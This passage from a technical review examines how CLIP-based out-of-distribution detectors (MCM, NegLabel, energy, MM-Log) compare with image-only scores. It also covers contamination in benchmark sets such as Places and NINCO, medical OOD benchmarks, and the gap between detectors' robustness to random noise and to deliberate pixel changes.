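| Maximum softmax probability, linear classifier | Labelled photographs | 59.89% | 82.04% |
| MCM | Class names | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| Energy, linear classifier | Labelled photographs | 35.92% | 92.26% |

In Ming and colleagues' paper, energy uses the same image encoder as MCM but no text, and it has a lower FPR95 on each of the four OOD sets. With the larger CLIP-L, its lead in average FPR95 grows from about 7 points to about 9. This is evidence against their claim, which they support with the Mahalanobis result, that vision-language features are better than visual features alone.

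The image-only scores use the same encoder but differ by 19 points of AUROC, so the poor Mahalanobis result is due more to that score than to the features. A likely cause is that the score magnifies differences in directions where the training images vary little, and these differences may have nothing to do with the class. Ming and colleagues point out that the score's covariance matrix can be inaccurate when images are scarce, but this can hardly be the problem on ImageNet-1k, where a single matrix for all classes can draw on more than a million photographs.

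MCM's result is still impressive, because it comes within 1.5 points of energy's AUROC without labelled photographs. On this evidence, class names are an easy substitute for labelled photographs but don't add anything that the photographs can't provide.

### Similar animals and missing birds

Ming and colleagues also tried image-only scores on their two harder tests. One uses the similar classes of ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, and the other uses Waterbirds, a set of birds on land or water. The table gives FPR95.

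| ID images | OOD images | Mahalanobis | Softmax, fine-tuned CLIP | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 78.32% | 9.38% | 5.00% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 43.03% | 12.51% | 12.91% |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds without birds | 2.21% | 39.57% | 5.87% |

According to the paper's summary, MCM beats "a common baseline with pure visual features" by 13.1 points of AUROC on similar classes. That baseline, the Mahalanobis distance, scored 85.60% with ImageNet-10 as the in-distribution dataset. The softmax score on a fine-tuned CLIP reached 98.31%, only 0.4 points below MCM. CLIP's image features therefore contain the information needed to tell a wolf from a dog, but the Mahalanobis distance uses it poorly.

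On Waterbirds the order is different. The missing bird probably changes the image vector a lot, which a distance picks up easily.

An image-only score can match or beat MCM on two of the three tests, but it's a different one each time. MCM is the only one of the three scores that does reasonably well on every test. This may be an advantage of using names, because MCM doesn't use the training photographs and so can't learn accidental patterns from them, as the fine-tuned classifier probably did with water and waterbirds.

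### A comparison that also changes the encoder

Lee and colleagues compared CLIP with older detectors on ImageNet-1k and the four usual OOD sets. For CLIP, they used the MCM score with an equal number of OOD prompts, such as "an unrelated object", added to the denominator. They computed the older scores with two networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a convolutional ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, the transformer design that CLIP-B also uses. The table gives each detector's average FPR95, recomputed from its four results.

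| Detector | ResNet-50 design | ViT-B/16 design |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 65.40% | 61.63% |
| Maximum logit | 52.60% | 58.70% |
| Energy | 54.85% | 54.58% |
| ODIN | 52.63% | 56.40% |
| CLIP with ID and OOD prompts | 36.34% | 32.88% |

Three of the paper's printed averages, 53.35% and 53.33% for energy and 58.65% for ODIN on the ViT, don't match the results they summarise. Correcting them doesn't affect the main comparison, in which CLIP's printed score of 32.87% is almost 20 points better than the best older score, 52.60%.

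Lee and colleagues write that the CLIP detectors did better on every OOD set and both measures. The one exception is the FPR95 on Textures, where the ViT version of CLIP had 47.38%, slightly worse than ODIN's 47.00% on the ResNet-50. On Places, CLIP's FPR95 of 29.82% was less than half the best older result. This pattern is consistent with their view that text helps most when the outliers differ in meaning, but it doesn't establish that view, because the CLIP and older detectors also used encoders trained on very different data.

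Their formal statement of the advantage doesn't help either. Under it, a vision-language detector performs at least as well as the worse of two others, one using only images and one using only text. They put the text-only detector's performance at about zero, since it doesn't use the image. The inequality then means only that CLIP's performance is at least about zero. It would have to use the better of the two detectors to mean that CLIP at least matches an image-only detector.

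Combining the two papers gives a rough idea of how much the encoder contributes. The Energy score had an FPR95 of 54.58% on the ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, and 35.92% on a linear classifier over CLIP-B's features. Both results use the same network design, score and test, so most of that 18.7-point improvement should come from CLIP's pretraining. CLIP with prompts is only another 3 points better, so by this calculation the encoder accounts for about 86% of the total improvement.

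The same calculation with the maximum softmax probability gives almost the opposite answer. Changing the encoder lowers FPR95 only from 61.63% to 59.89%, so the prompts would have to account for the remaining 27 points. Neither estimate is reliable, since the two papers trained their classifiers differently. But the contrast shows that the encoder's share of the improvement depends on how well the score uses the encoder's features. Energy is the stronger score here, so its estimate seems the better guide to what an image-only detector can achieve.

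Even a perfect comparison on CLIP's features couldn't rule out a contribution from language, because the image encoder learned from captions. Testing for that would require an encoder trained on a similar amount of data without text, such as Meta's DINOv2, which learns from images alone. If energy worked equally well on its features, captions would not be necessary. Neither Ming and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues made this comparison. Ming and colleagues do compare MCM with an image-only vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, which had an FPR95 of 45.12%, slightly worse than MCM. They describe the two as having the same encoder configuration, meaning the same design, but the weights come from different training.

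### Changing only the words

The best evidence that the words help comes from experiments that change only the text and keep the encoder and test images fixed. In the NegLabel experiments, which used CLIP-B as the image encoder, FPR95 fell from 34.69% with random dictionary words to 25.40% with selected words and 14.69% with the true OOD names.

NegLabel also does about 10 points better than energy on CLIP-B's features, although energy uses labelled photographs. The classifier behind the energy score covers only the thousand ImageNet classes, while NegLabel can also compare an image with words for other things. An image-only detector could in principle compare an image with photographs of thousands of other things, but someone would have to collect those photographs, whereas the words are already in a dictionary.

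Random words improve on MCM by about 8 points, perhaps because any large, varied set of words contains some that suit the outliers. The true names improve the result further, so meaning matters too. Words for things outside the listed classes therefore add information that the older scores lack, while the names of the listed classes mostly save the user from collecting photographs.

### The gap between image vectors and text vectors

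Names may also describe a class less accurately than photographs do. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors form separate groups in the shared space, an effect called the modality gap. Even a matching image and text usually have a cosine similarity below 0.3. Hu and colleagues argue that class-name vectors are therefore misaligned with the best image-based vectors, and that better prompts alone can't fix this.

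They start from an ideal case in which the user has labelled images with vectors $v_i$. For each class $y$, they look for the vector $w_y$ of length 1 that makes the usual classification loss as small as possible. Up to scaling, the best vector is

$$w_y^* \propto \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} (1-\pi_{iy})\, v_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\, y_i \neq y} \pi_{iy}\, v_i$$

where $\pi_{iy}$ is the probability that the resulting classifier gives class $y$ for image $i$. Images of the class count positively, and more so if the classifier is unsure of them. Images of other classes count negatively if the classifier confuses them with $y$.

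The best vector is thus a weighted sum of image vectors, so it lies in the subspace that those vectors span. A text vector $t_y$ may lie partly outside. If $\mathrm{proj}(t_y)$ is the part inside the subspace, then

$$\lVert t_y - w_y^* \rVert^2 \;\geq\; 2\big(1 - \lVert \mathrm{proj}(t_y) \rVert\big)$$

The proof uses the fact that both vectors have length 1, so their squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine. Only the part of $t_y$ inside the subspace contributes to the cosine, so the cosine can't exceed the length of that part.

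This bound is probably zero in practice. CLIP-B's vectors have 512 coordinates, so 512 sufficiently varied images span the whole space, and no text vector can have a part outside it. The bound is positive only if all the image vectors lie exactly in a smaller subspace, which is unlikely with a million photographs.

Any part of a text vector outside the subspace is at right angles to every image vector in the subspace, so it adds nothing to their similarity with the text vector. It only leaves less of the text vector's length inside the subspace. The theorem therefore measures a mismatch that has little effect on detection scores for those images.

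The same applies to much of the modality gap. If every text vector were shifted by the same amount relative to the best image-based vector, all the similarities for a given image would change by roughly the same amount, and the softmax would cancel the change. A shared shift could still affect the raw maximum, because the size of the change can vary between images. For MCM and NegLabel, the harmful errors are those that differ from name to name, for example if "crane" lies closer to pictures of machines than to pictures of the bird.

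### What the remedy learns

The remedy proposed by Hu and colleagues is the gradual learning described in the previous section, which starts from the text vectors and adjusts them as images arrive. It has no labels to learn from, so it uses CLIP's own predictions instead. An image with a high NegLabel score updates the vectors of the listed classes, and one with a low score updates those of the negative labels. Working out the gradient of the published loss shows that each vector in the group moves by

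$$\Delta w_y \propto (P_y - \pi_y)\, v$$

before the method scales it back to length 1. Here $v$ is the image vector, $P_y$ is the probability from CLIP's text vectors, and $\pi_y$ is the probability from the current image-based vectors. A vector moves towards the image if CLIP's text gives its class a higher probability than the current vectors do.

The two sets of vectors start out identical. If both probabilities used the same temperature, $P_y$ would equal $\pi_y$ for every image, so the original text vectors would already be optimal and the vectors would never move. The method can learn only because it uses a separate temperature for $\pi_y$. If this temperature is higher, $\pi_y$ is less sharp than $P_y$, and the vector of the most probable class moves towards the image.

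So CLIP's predictions don't show where the text vectors are wrong. The method moves each vector towards images that CLIP already associates with the corresponding word. This can still help, since the vector then reflects how the class looks in the incoming images. But if CLIP consistently confuses two classes, the method will tend to reinforce the confusion. The paper guarantees that the average loss converges to that of the best fixed set of vectors, but this loss also measures agreement with CLIP's predictions, not with the true classes.

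The method nonetheless roughly halves NegLabel's average FPR95. It also adapts to the OOD images in the stream, so a smaller modality gap may not explain the whole improvement.

### Keeping the original encoder

Tamang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the image encoder. Their detector, MM-Log, learns from a few labelled photographs but keeps the original CLIP as a check. For every image it computes two vectors, one from the original encoder ($v_0$) and one from an adapted copy ($v_a$). Each class name likewise has an original text vector ($t_0$) and a learned one ($t_a$). The logit for a class is the sum of all four similarities:

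$$(v_0 + v_a)\cdot(t_0 + t_a) = v_0\cdot t_0 + v_0\cdot t_a + v_a\cdot t_0 + v_a\cdot t_a$$

The detection score is the negative energy of these logits.

Leaving out some of the similarities shows what each side contributes. The table gives average FPR95, and the harder sets are OpenImage-O, NINCO and ImageNet-O.

| Image vectors | Text vectors | Four usual sets | Harder sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 42.63% | 58.77% |
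| Adapted | Adapted | 45.88% | 65.11% |
| Adapted | Both | 38.85% | 64.21% |
| Both | Adapted | 21.37% | 43.93% |
| Both | Both | 18.53% | 41.32% |

(The paper prints 41.77% for the third result on the usual sets, but its four components average 38.85%.)

Adaptation alone makes detection worse. Restoring the original text vectors helps somewhat on the usual sets and hardly at all on the harder ones. Restoring the original image vectors cuts FPR95 by more than half on the usual sets and by 21 points on the harder ones. Keeping the image features that CLIP had before fine-tuning therefore matters most.

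Tamang and colleagues explain this by how the two versions differ. If the adapted encoder gives an OOD image a misleading vector, that vector will often point in a different direction from the original one. The sum of the two is then shorter, which limits how high the score can be. The original and learned text vectors can also differ, but they are the same for every image, which may be why the image side contributes more.

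They also prove that a threshold can separate two images if, for one image, the original and adapted vectors (of the image or of the text) differ by an angle greater than $2\epsilon$ and, for the other, every image vector is within $\epsilon$ of every text vector. The modality gap makes this condition nearly impossible to meet. The original image and text vectors rarely have a cosine above 0.3, so $\epsilon$ must be at least about 72.5 degrees. The original and adapted vectors would then have to differ by more than 145 degrees, which means pointing in almost opposite directions. Tamang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound shows only that the score is sensitive to such differences, and that whether the differences are larger for OOD images is an empirical question.

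Using the original features doesn't make words for things outside the ID classes redundant. MM-Log did better than NegLabel with ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, with an FPR95 of 0.87% compared with 5.10%. But NegLabel did better when the datasets were swapped, with 4.60% compared with 11.79% for MM-Log.

### Can any threshold reject the outliers?

Some outliers may match the label list so well that no threshold can separate them from ID images. Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, tried to define when this happens for the raw maximum similarity score. They subtract the average score of the OOD images from $m$, the average score of the ID images. They call the OOD set soft if the difference is at least a chosen value $\eta$, and hard if it is at most $\eta$.

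For a soft set, they prove that

$$\text{AUROC} \;\geq\; \frac{\eta^2}{\eta^2 + \nu}$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the ID scores plus that of the OOD scores. For a hard set, they prove that any threshold $\ell$ below $m - \eta$ accepts at least the following share of OOD images:

$$\text{FPR} \;\geq\; \frac{m - \eta - \ell}{1 - \ell}$$

No cosine can exceed 1, so an average above the threshold requires at least some images above it. Sekeh and Wisell conclude that a threshold that accepts the ID images will also accept hard OOD images at nearly the same guaranteed rate.

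The formula guarantees only a minimum acceptance rate. Suppose the ID images average 0.27, the OOD images average 0.25, and the threshold is 0.24. The detector is then guaranteed to accept at least 3.9% of the ID images and 1.3% of the OOD images. These minimums are close together, but the true rates could be far apart, because the difference between the averages matters only relative to the spread of the scores. If every ID image scored exactly 0.27 and every OOD image exactly 0.25, a threshold of 0.26 would separate them perfectly, even though the set counts as hard for $\eta = 0.02$.

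The guarantee for soft sets is also weak at CLIP's scale. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.02, the averages must differ by about 0.085 to guarantee an AUROC of 90%, which is a large difference for similarities that mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

Sekeh and Wisell's strongest result is an upper limit on AUROC when OOD images score higher on average than ID images. The limit falls below chance if the difference is large enough compared with the spread, but it applies only to the raw maximum. In the three-name example used for MCM, the OOD photograph had the highest raw maximum but the lowest MCM score, so outliers that can't be rejected with one score may be easy to reject with another.

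The image encoder limits every score, because all the detectors discussed here compare an image's vectors with something else, such as words, class means or stored images. If the encoder gives the same vectors to a dog, which is a listed class, and a wolf, which is not, no choice of words or threshold can separate them.

Sekeh and Wisell also consider a detector that learns one set of classes after another and keeps all the names. Adding names can't lower an image's highest similarity, so at a fixed threshold the detector still accepts every image it accepted before, and may accept more. Sekeh and Wisell count images of earlier classes as OOD and show that the error rate on them can never fall. But the names of those classes are still on the list, so under the label-list definition the images are ID and the detector is right to accept them. A user who no longer wants a class can remove its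 name.

### Is membership of a list the right question?

The argument over words and encoders rests on the assumption that the scores measure the right thing, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute for detectors built on supervised classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that uncertainty-based scores measure how uncertain the classifier is and feature-based scores measure how far away an input is in feature space, neither of which is the same as being OOD.

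Being OOD is different from being hard to classify or far from the training data. A classifier may be unsure whether a husky is a wolf, although the husky is ID, and it may confidently label a fox as a dog, although the fox is OOD. A pencil sketch of a dog may be far from all the training photographs and still show a dog, while an unlisted breed may be very close to the listed ones.

Li and colleagues argue that these confusions cause errors that improving the model can't remove. They examined larger models and more data, combinations of logits and features, better estimates of the model's uncertainty, and training on example outliers. In their view, none of these corrects the mismatch between what the scores measure and what users want to know. They also find that generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, have their own fundamental limitations.

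The label-list definition answers part of this criticism, because it doesn't count an image as OOD just for having an unusual style or being hard to assign to one of two listed classes. CLIP's encoder is also better suited to the task than a network trained only on the listed classes. Training a network only to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to preserve the features that distinguish a dog from a fox, whereas CLIP also learns from captions that mention foxes.

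But a clearer definition doesn't change what a score measures. MCM still gives a somewhat lower score to a photograph that fits two listed names equally well. So Li and colleagues' objection to uncertainty scores applies to MCM too, although they direct it at supervised models.

NegLabel comes closer to testing whether any of the listed names fits the image, because it compares them as a group with words for other things. But its score still depends on which other words are used. Testing for a fit directly would require the probability that each name is true of the image, independently of the other names, which a softmax over a list of words doesn't provide.

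## What the test sets leave out

Almost every error rate in the previous sections was computed on the assumption that the images in an OOD set show nothing on the label list. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected the images for *In or Out?* (2023) and found that the assumption was false for most of the common sets.

### ImageNet objects among the outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues counted an image as OOD for ImageNet-1k only if none of the thousand classes appeared in it, even in the background. They drew 400 random images from each set and searched them by eye, ignoring unclear cases. The table shows some of the results.

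| OOD set | Images showing an ImageNet-1k class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way. This audit did not cover SUN, but Bai and colleagues counted 145 in 400 images there, or about 36%.

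Some of the contamination comes from the categories themselves. Places has a category "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". The people who assembled the Places subset picked 50 scene categories they believed were absent from ImageNet, but they missed overlaps like this one. The rest comes from objects that happen to be in the pictures. A picture of the sky may contain a plane, a table knife often lies next to a plate, and the "striped" category in Textures includes zebras. Filtering by category name can't remove these, so the 2025 survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues seems too generous in describing the benchmark's sets as rigorously filtered.

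### How contamination distorts FPR95

Let $p$ be the share of an OOD set that shows a listed class, $a$ the share of those images that the detector accepts, and $f$ the share of real outliers that it accepts. The published number is then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

although only $f$ is an error rate. Suppose $p$ is 60%. A detector that accepts 40% of the contaminated images and 30% of the real outliers gets 36%. One that accepts 90% and 10% gets 58%, so it looks much worse even though it lets through only a third as many real outliers.

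In a real case reported by Bitterwolf and colleagues, a strong vision transformer recognised a pole beside an empty desert road and confidently accepted the image, since ImageNet has a class for poles. This counted as a mistake because the image was labelled an outlier. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and gave the image a low score, which counted as correct. When they removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points with the maximum softmax probability and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

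Bai and colleagues' count implies that even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 34% on SUN, 56.5% on Places, 24.3% on Textures and 2.4% on iNaturalist, an average of about 29%. Many published detectors already average less than that. CoEvo averages 10.22%, and it could only reach its 23.51% on Places by rejecting at least 60% of the images there that show an ImageNet class.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the label list is for, as with the dog beside the piano. Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule is stricter than most users need, but it suits someone who wants to know whether a listed object appears anywhere in the picture. Still, part of an improvement from 25% to 10% on the usual test may come from rejecting more pictures that contain listed objects, rather than from better detection of unlisted ones.

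### NINCO, a test set checked by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set requires looking at every image, because an automatic filter would already have to solve OOD detection. They therefore built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species of animals, plants or fungi, and others include foods and household objects.

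The researchers who built NINCO first checked each candidate class against ImageNet's definitions and excluded any that fit a broad reading of them. They left out the Sumatran orangutan, for example, because one of the names for ImageNet's orangutan class is "orangutan", even though another refers only to the Bornean species. They then inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's top five guesses as a reminder of what to look for, and removed any that were ambiguous.

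The next table shows FPR95 on NINCO, averaged over the 64 classes. ImageNet-21K is the larger collection that ImageNet-1k comes from, and ImageNet-12K is a subset of ImageNet-21K.

| Model | Score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B, zero-shot | MCM | 79.8% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | MCM | 67.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1k | Maximum softmax probability | 72.4% |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-1k | Maximum softmax probability | 69.5% |
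| CLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned on ImageNet-12K and then 1k | MCM with class means instead of names | 39.1% |
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-21K and then 1k | Mahalanobis distance | 27.5% |

CLIP-B with MCM does worse on NINCO than an ordinary ResNet-50 with the oldest score in the field. On the four usual test sets, however, Lee and colleagues found that CLIP did far better than the same kind of classifier. The NINCO figure agrees with the 79.33% that Ansari and colleagues later measured, so it's unlikely to be caused by one particular implementation.

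This supports the earlier conclusion that class names are convenient but carry less information than labelled photographs. The fifth row suggests that CLIP's pretraining isn't the problem, since a model that starts from it can do well after fine-tuning. But that model also uses larger images and has seen many more labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing names with image averages.

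The errors concentrate in a few classes. The best detector in the study, a transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, usually as bagels. A transformer with all the ImageNet-21K names identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so they can be distinguished from sea lions. This is encouraging for negative labels if they include the right word, but NegLabel may well leave it out because it chooses words distant from the known class names.

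Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of synthetic images, such as plain black frames and noise, which any detector should reject. They count a detector as failing a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance with a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, accepted every black, white and grey image. CLIP's zero-shot scores did well on these tests. The usual benchmark can't show this advantage, which matters in practice because a camera may be left with its lens cap on.

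### Near and far OOD in the same comparison

Recent progress looks weakest on near-OOD detection. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark suite, uses SSB-hard and NINCO as its near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1k. SSB-hard consists of ImageNet-21K classes chosen for their closeness to ImageNet-1k classes in WordNet. In Tang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, CoEvo's FPR95 was 60% lower than NegLabel's on the four usual sets but only 7% lower on SSB-hard and NINCO, where CoEvo still accepted almost two thirds of the images as in-distribution.

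Contamination also inflates the near-OOD figure. If SSB-hard contains 41.6% ImageNet objects, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% on it, or 20% when averaged with NINCO. Contamination might therefore explain up to 20 of CoEvo's 65 points. SSB-hard is still difficult after cleaning. A ResNet-50 with the maximum softmax probability accepted 90.1% of Bitterwolf and colleagues' SSB-hard sample before cleaning and 81.2% afterward.

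Splitting ImageNet-1k into ID and OOD classes avoids the overlapping categories, because each photograph has one label from a single list, but it doesn't remove incidental objects or guarantee a hard test. On the four splits in the NegPrompt paper, even the maximum logit accepted only about 12% of the outliers. Detectors that accept most of NINCO can look nearly perfect on such splits, probably because the label lists are shorter and an outlier has fewer names to match by accident.

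Of these tests, NINCO deserves the most weight, because its errors are almost certainly real errors.

### Does it matter whether CLIP has seen the outliers before?

Fifty-five of NINCO's 64 classes also occur in ImageNet-21K, so the transformer with the best result had trained on labelled pictures of most of its "outliers". This would be a leak in the older sense of OOD, though not under the label-list definition, but it still limits what a good result means. CLIP may separate pianos from dogs because it has learned to recognise pianos well, and it may do worse on a device nobody had photographed before 2021.

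Bitterwolf and colleagues noticed no substantial difference between the two groups of classes in how much pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped, though the larger gain was not always on the same group. With the Mahalanobis distance, pretraining lowered a ViT-B's FPR95 by 34 points on the 55 overlapping classes and by 25 points on the other nine. For a ConvNeXt, the reductions were 14 and 28 points, respectively. Nine classes are too few to settle the question, and the authors warn that the groups also differ in difficulty.

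For zero-shot CLIP, overlap with ImageNet-21K is at most a rough sign of how common something is in web photographs. CLIP-B with MCM had an average FPR95 of 62.8% on the nine classes outside ImageNet-21K, and its overall average of 79.8% implies about 83% on the other 55. One would expect the opposite if familiarity helped. A ResNet-50 with a similar score, which had trained on neither group, also did better on the nine classes, but only by about six points. The nine may simply look less like ImageNet classes.

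Pretraining data affect detection more broadly. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) applied MCM to 51 zero-shot CLIP models, some trained on OpenAI's image–text pairs and others on LAION, a public web dataset. Among models trained on data from the same source, those that classified ImageNet more accurately also detected outliers better. At equal accuracy, the models trained on OpenAI's data did better on three of the five OOD sets, and the source of the data mattered more than the amount.

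Lee and colleagues report results for two ViT-B/16 models. The one trained on LAION had a lower FPR95 than OpenAI's on iNaturalist (18.30% vs. 23.80%), but a higher one on Textures (55.43% vs. 47.38%). This would be consistent with LAION having more captioned plants and fewer captioned surfaces than OpenAI's data, but neither paper includes a count of what the training images show. A direct test would be to train two CLIP models on the same captions, with every picture of one class removed from the second model's data, and compare how well each rejects that class.

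### When the style changes and the class does not

Full-spectrum tests add restyled or degraded images of the listed classes, which the detector must still accept.

AUROC makes the effect easy to calculate. If a share $q$ of the ID images is restyled, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = (1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{restyled}}$$

where each term compares one kind of ID image with the same outliers. A detector with 95% on ordinary photographs and 70% on sketches gets 82.5% if half the ID images are sketches. One that rejects anything visually unusual can do well on the ordinary test and fail here. Jiang and colleagues' experiment with sketches as ID images, in which MCM's FPR95 rose to 70.13%, was a partial version of this test.

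Hospitals use different scanners, so medicine has an obvious need for full-spectrum detection, which accepts images of known classes even when their style or source changes. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* describes its benchmark as full-spectrum, but it treats images of a listed disease as outliers if they come from another device or organ. The stated reason is that a system should notice when someone feeds a CT scan to a model meant for X-rays, and might then pass the scan to a more suitable model.

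The benchmark uses three label lists with two names each. The first is "normal eye" and "diabetic retinopathy", for ordinary photographs of the retina. The second is "normal chest" and "pneumonia", for X-rays. The third is "benign tissue" and "adenocarcinoma", a type of cancer, for microscope images of the lung. The outliers for each list are unlisted diseases, listed conditions in a different kind of image, and 300 ordinary photographs from ImageNet.

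The next table gives AUROC for one medical CLIP-style model per field. For "detailed prompts", the paper's own method, ChatGPT-4o describes each condition, mentioning the organ, the type of scan and typical signs. LoCoOp used 50 images per class.

| Model | Outliers | MCM | MCM, detailed prompts | LoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR (eye) | Unlisted diseases | 53.9% | 66.7% | 72.6% |
| | Ultrawide-field images | 42.4% | 87.7% | 52.3% |
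| | ImageNet photographs | 76.4% | 82.4% | 92.1% |
| UniMed-CLIP (chest) | COVID-19 pneumonia | 53.7% | 71.1% | 74.5% |
| | CT scans | 75.9% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| | ImageNet photographs | 62.9% | 35.1% | 45.7% |
| QuiltNet (tissue) | Squamous cell carcinoma | 55.9% | 63.0% | 55.6% |
| | Colon tissue | 39.8% | 37.5% | 57.2% |
| | ImageNet photographs | 51.9% | 59.3% | 63.1% |

With plain MCM, all three models are close to chance on unlisted diseases, the case that matters most to a patient. Yet FLAIR reached an AUROC of 94.28% at telling the two listed conditions apart.

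The short label list explains part of this. With two names, the MCM score reduces to

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|s_1 - s_2|/\tau}}$$

so it depends only on the difference between the two similarities. A clear case of retinopathy scores high and a borderline case scores low. An eye with glaucoma can score either way, depending on which of the two names it happens to resemble more. The score measures how decided the diagnosis is, which is the confusion that Li, Lu and colleagues described for supervised classifiers.

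It also explains how a chest model can give ordinary photographs higher scores than X-rays. With one level of detailed prompts, UniMed-CLIP's AUROC against ImageNet photographs was 13.3%, so a random photograph outscored a random X-ray about 87% of the time. According to the paper, some medical models put all natural images into a single class, which makes the difference between the two similarities large. By contrast, OpenAI-style CLIP without medical training separated ImageNet photographs from medical images with an AUROC above 99%, but was at chance in telling healthy eyes from diseased ones. A hospital could perhaps use it as a first filter before the medical model, though the paper doesn't test this combination.

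In the rows for listed conditions in another kind of image, a higher AUROC is a worse result if the detector is supposed to accept such images. For FLAIR, detailed prompts raise the AUROC for ultrawide-field images from 42.4% to 87.7%, which counts as a large improvement in the paper. In a full-spectrum test as Miyai and colleagues define it, the same change is a large deterioration, because the detector would now reject many images of a disease on the list. The right reading depends on whether FLAIR still diagnoses ultrawide-field images correctly. If it doesn't, rejecting them is safer, and the label list alone is a poor definition of what the system should accept.

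Whether an image shows a new class or a listed class in a new setting can depend on how precisely the class names are written. COVID-19 pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia, and the list includes "pneumonia", so these "outliers" resemble the overlapping categories in Places. Colon cancer is a listed class in a new setting if the listed name is "adenocarcinoma", but a different class if the name is "lung adenocarcinoma".

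### Noisy images and reworded prompts

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues tested how perturbing the images and the text affects the score that uses ID and OOD prompts. They added several kinds of noise and blur to both ID and OOD images at increasing strength, and in most cases AUROC stayed stable or fell slowly. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered AUROC more at high strength.

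This is encouraging for ranking, but a deployed detector also has a fixed threshold. If noise lowers the scores of ID and OOD images by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, but the detector starts rejecting some ID images it used to accept. To test for this, researchers could set the threshold on clean images and count how many noisy ID images the detector rejects.

Lee and colleagues changed the text by replacing words in the ID prompts with synonyms, paraphrasing whole prompts or altering the sentence structure. They left the OOD prompts unchanged. AUROC tended to fall, sometimes substantially, as the new prompts moved further from the originals in CLIP's text space. The correlation was about −0.42, so distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation, and a user can't tell from distance alone whether a new wording will harm detection. Even a small change can reduce performance sharply,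 as NegLabel's 11-point loss with an ordinary photo prompt shows.

They also tried adding a broader category to the OOD prompts, for example "a photo of a pet" when the ID classes were breeds of cats and dogs. Detection became significantly worse on all four specialised datasets because every ID image also fit the added prompt. A carelessly chosen negative label causes the same problem if it describes the ID images.

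Lee and colleagues also claim that detection is vulnerable to corrupted text, such as typing errors or deliberate manipulation, but their experiments vary only the length and vocabulary of ordinary OOD prompts. Performance fluctuates with these changes, and longer prompts tend to hurt it on Textures. Misspelling "retinopathy" may well harm the score too, but that would have to be tested directly.

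The reported contrast between robustness to image noise and fragility to text changes is less firm than it sounds, because there is no common scale for comparing the size of the two disturbances. Moderate noise leaves a dog recognisable as a dog, but a synonym can change which things a name covers.

In most of the detectors described so far, the operator writes the class names and prompts, and CLIP encodes them before any image arrives, so someone who submits an image can't change them. Sensitivity to wording is then mainly a setup problem. The operator can compare several phrasings on sample images and use the best one from then on. This protection disappears if end users type their own class names, and it is weaker in methods such as ZOC, ANTS and CoEvo, where the incoming images influence which words the detector uses.

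### Why noise says little about deliberate attacks

The person submitting an image controls its pixels and can alter them on purpose. Lee and colleagues' noise tests are not evidence of safety against deliberate changes, as a short calculation shows.

Let $g_i$ be the slope of the detection score with respect to pixel value $i$, and suppose that each value moves up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by

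$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}$$

If an attacker picks every direction to raise the score, nothing cancels and the change is

$$\varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |g_i|$$

An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If the detector's score is about equally sensitive to each value, a change chosen to shift the score moves it about $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 388, times as far as random noise of the same size. Real sensitivities vary, which reduces the ratio, and the approximation holds only for small changes. Still, a detector can easily withstand random noise and fail against a chosen change of the same size that nobody would notice.

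ODIN improves detection by using the gradient of the model's score to make small changes to an image's pixels. An attacker could use the same kind of change to push an outlier's score above the threshold, or to make the detector reject a legitimate image. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, and those of OpenAI's CLIP are public.

### How many alarms are real

Even when the test sets are clean and nobody has manipulated the inputs, an error rate alone doesn't show how often a flag will be wrong. When outliers are rare, most flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example with 100 outliers among 10,000 images.

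The next table repeats that calculation for MCM, CoEvo and a detector that misses nothing.

| Detector and test | FPR95 | Outliers caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, four usual sets | 42.74% | 57 | 495 | 10.4% |
| CoEvo, four usual sets | 10.22% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
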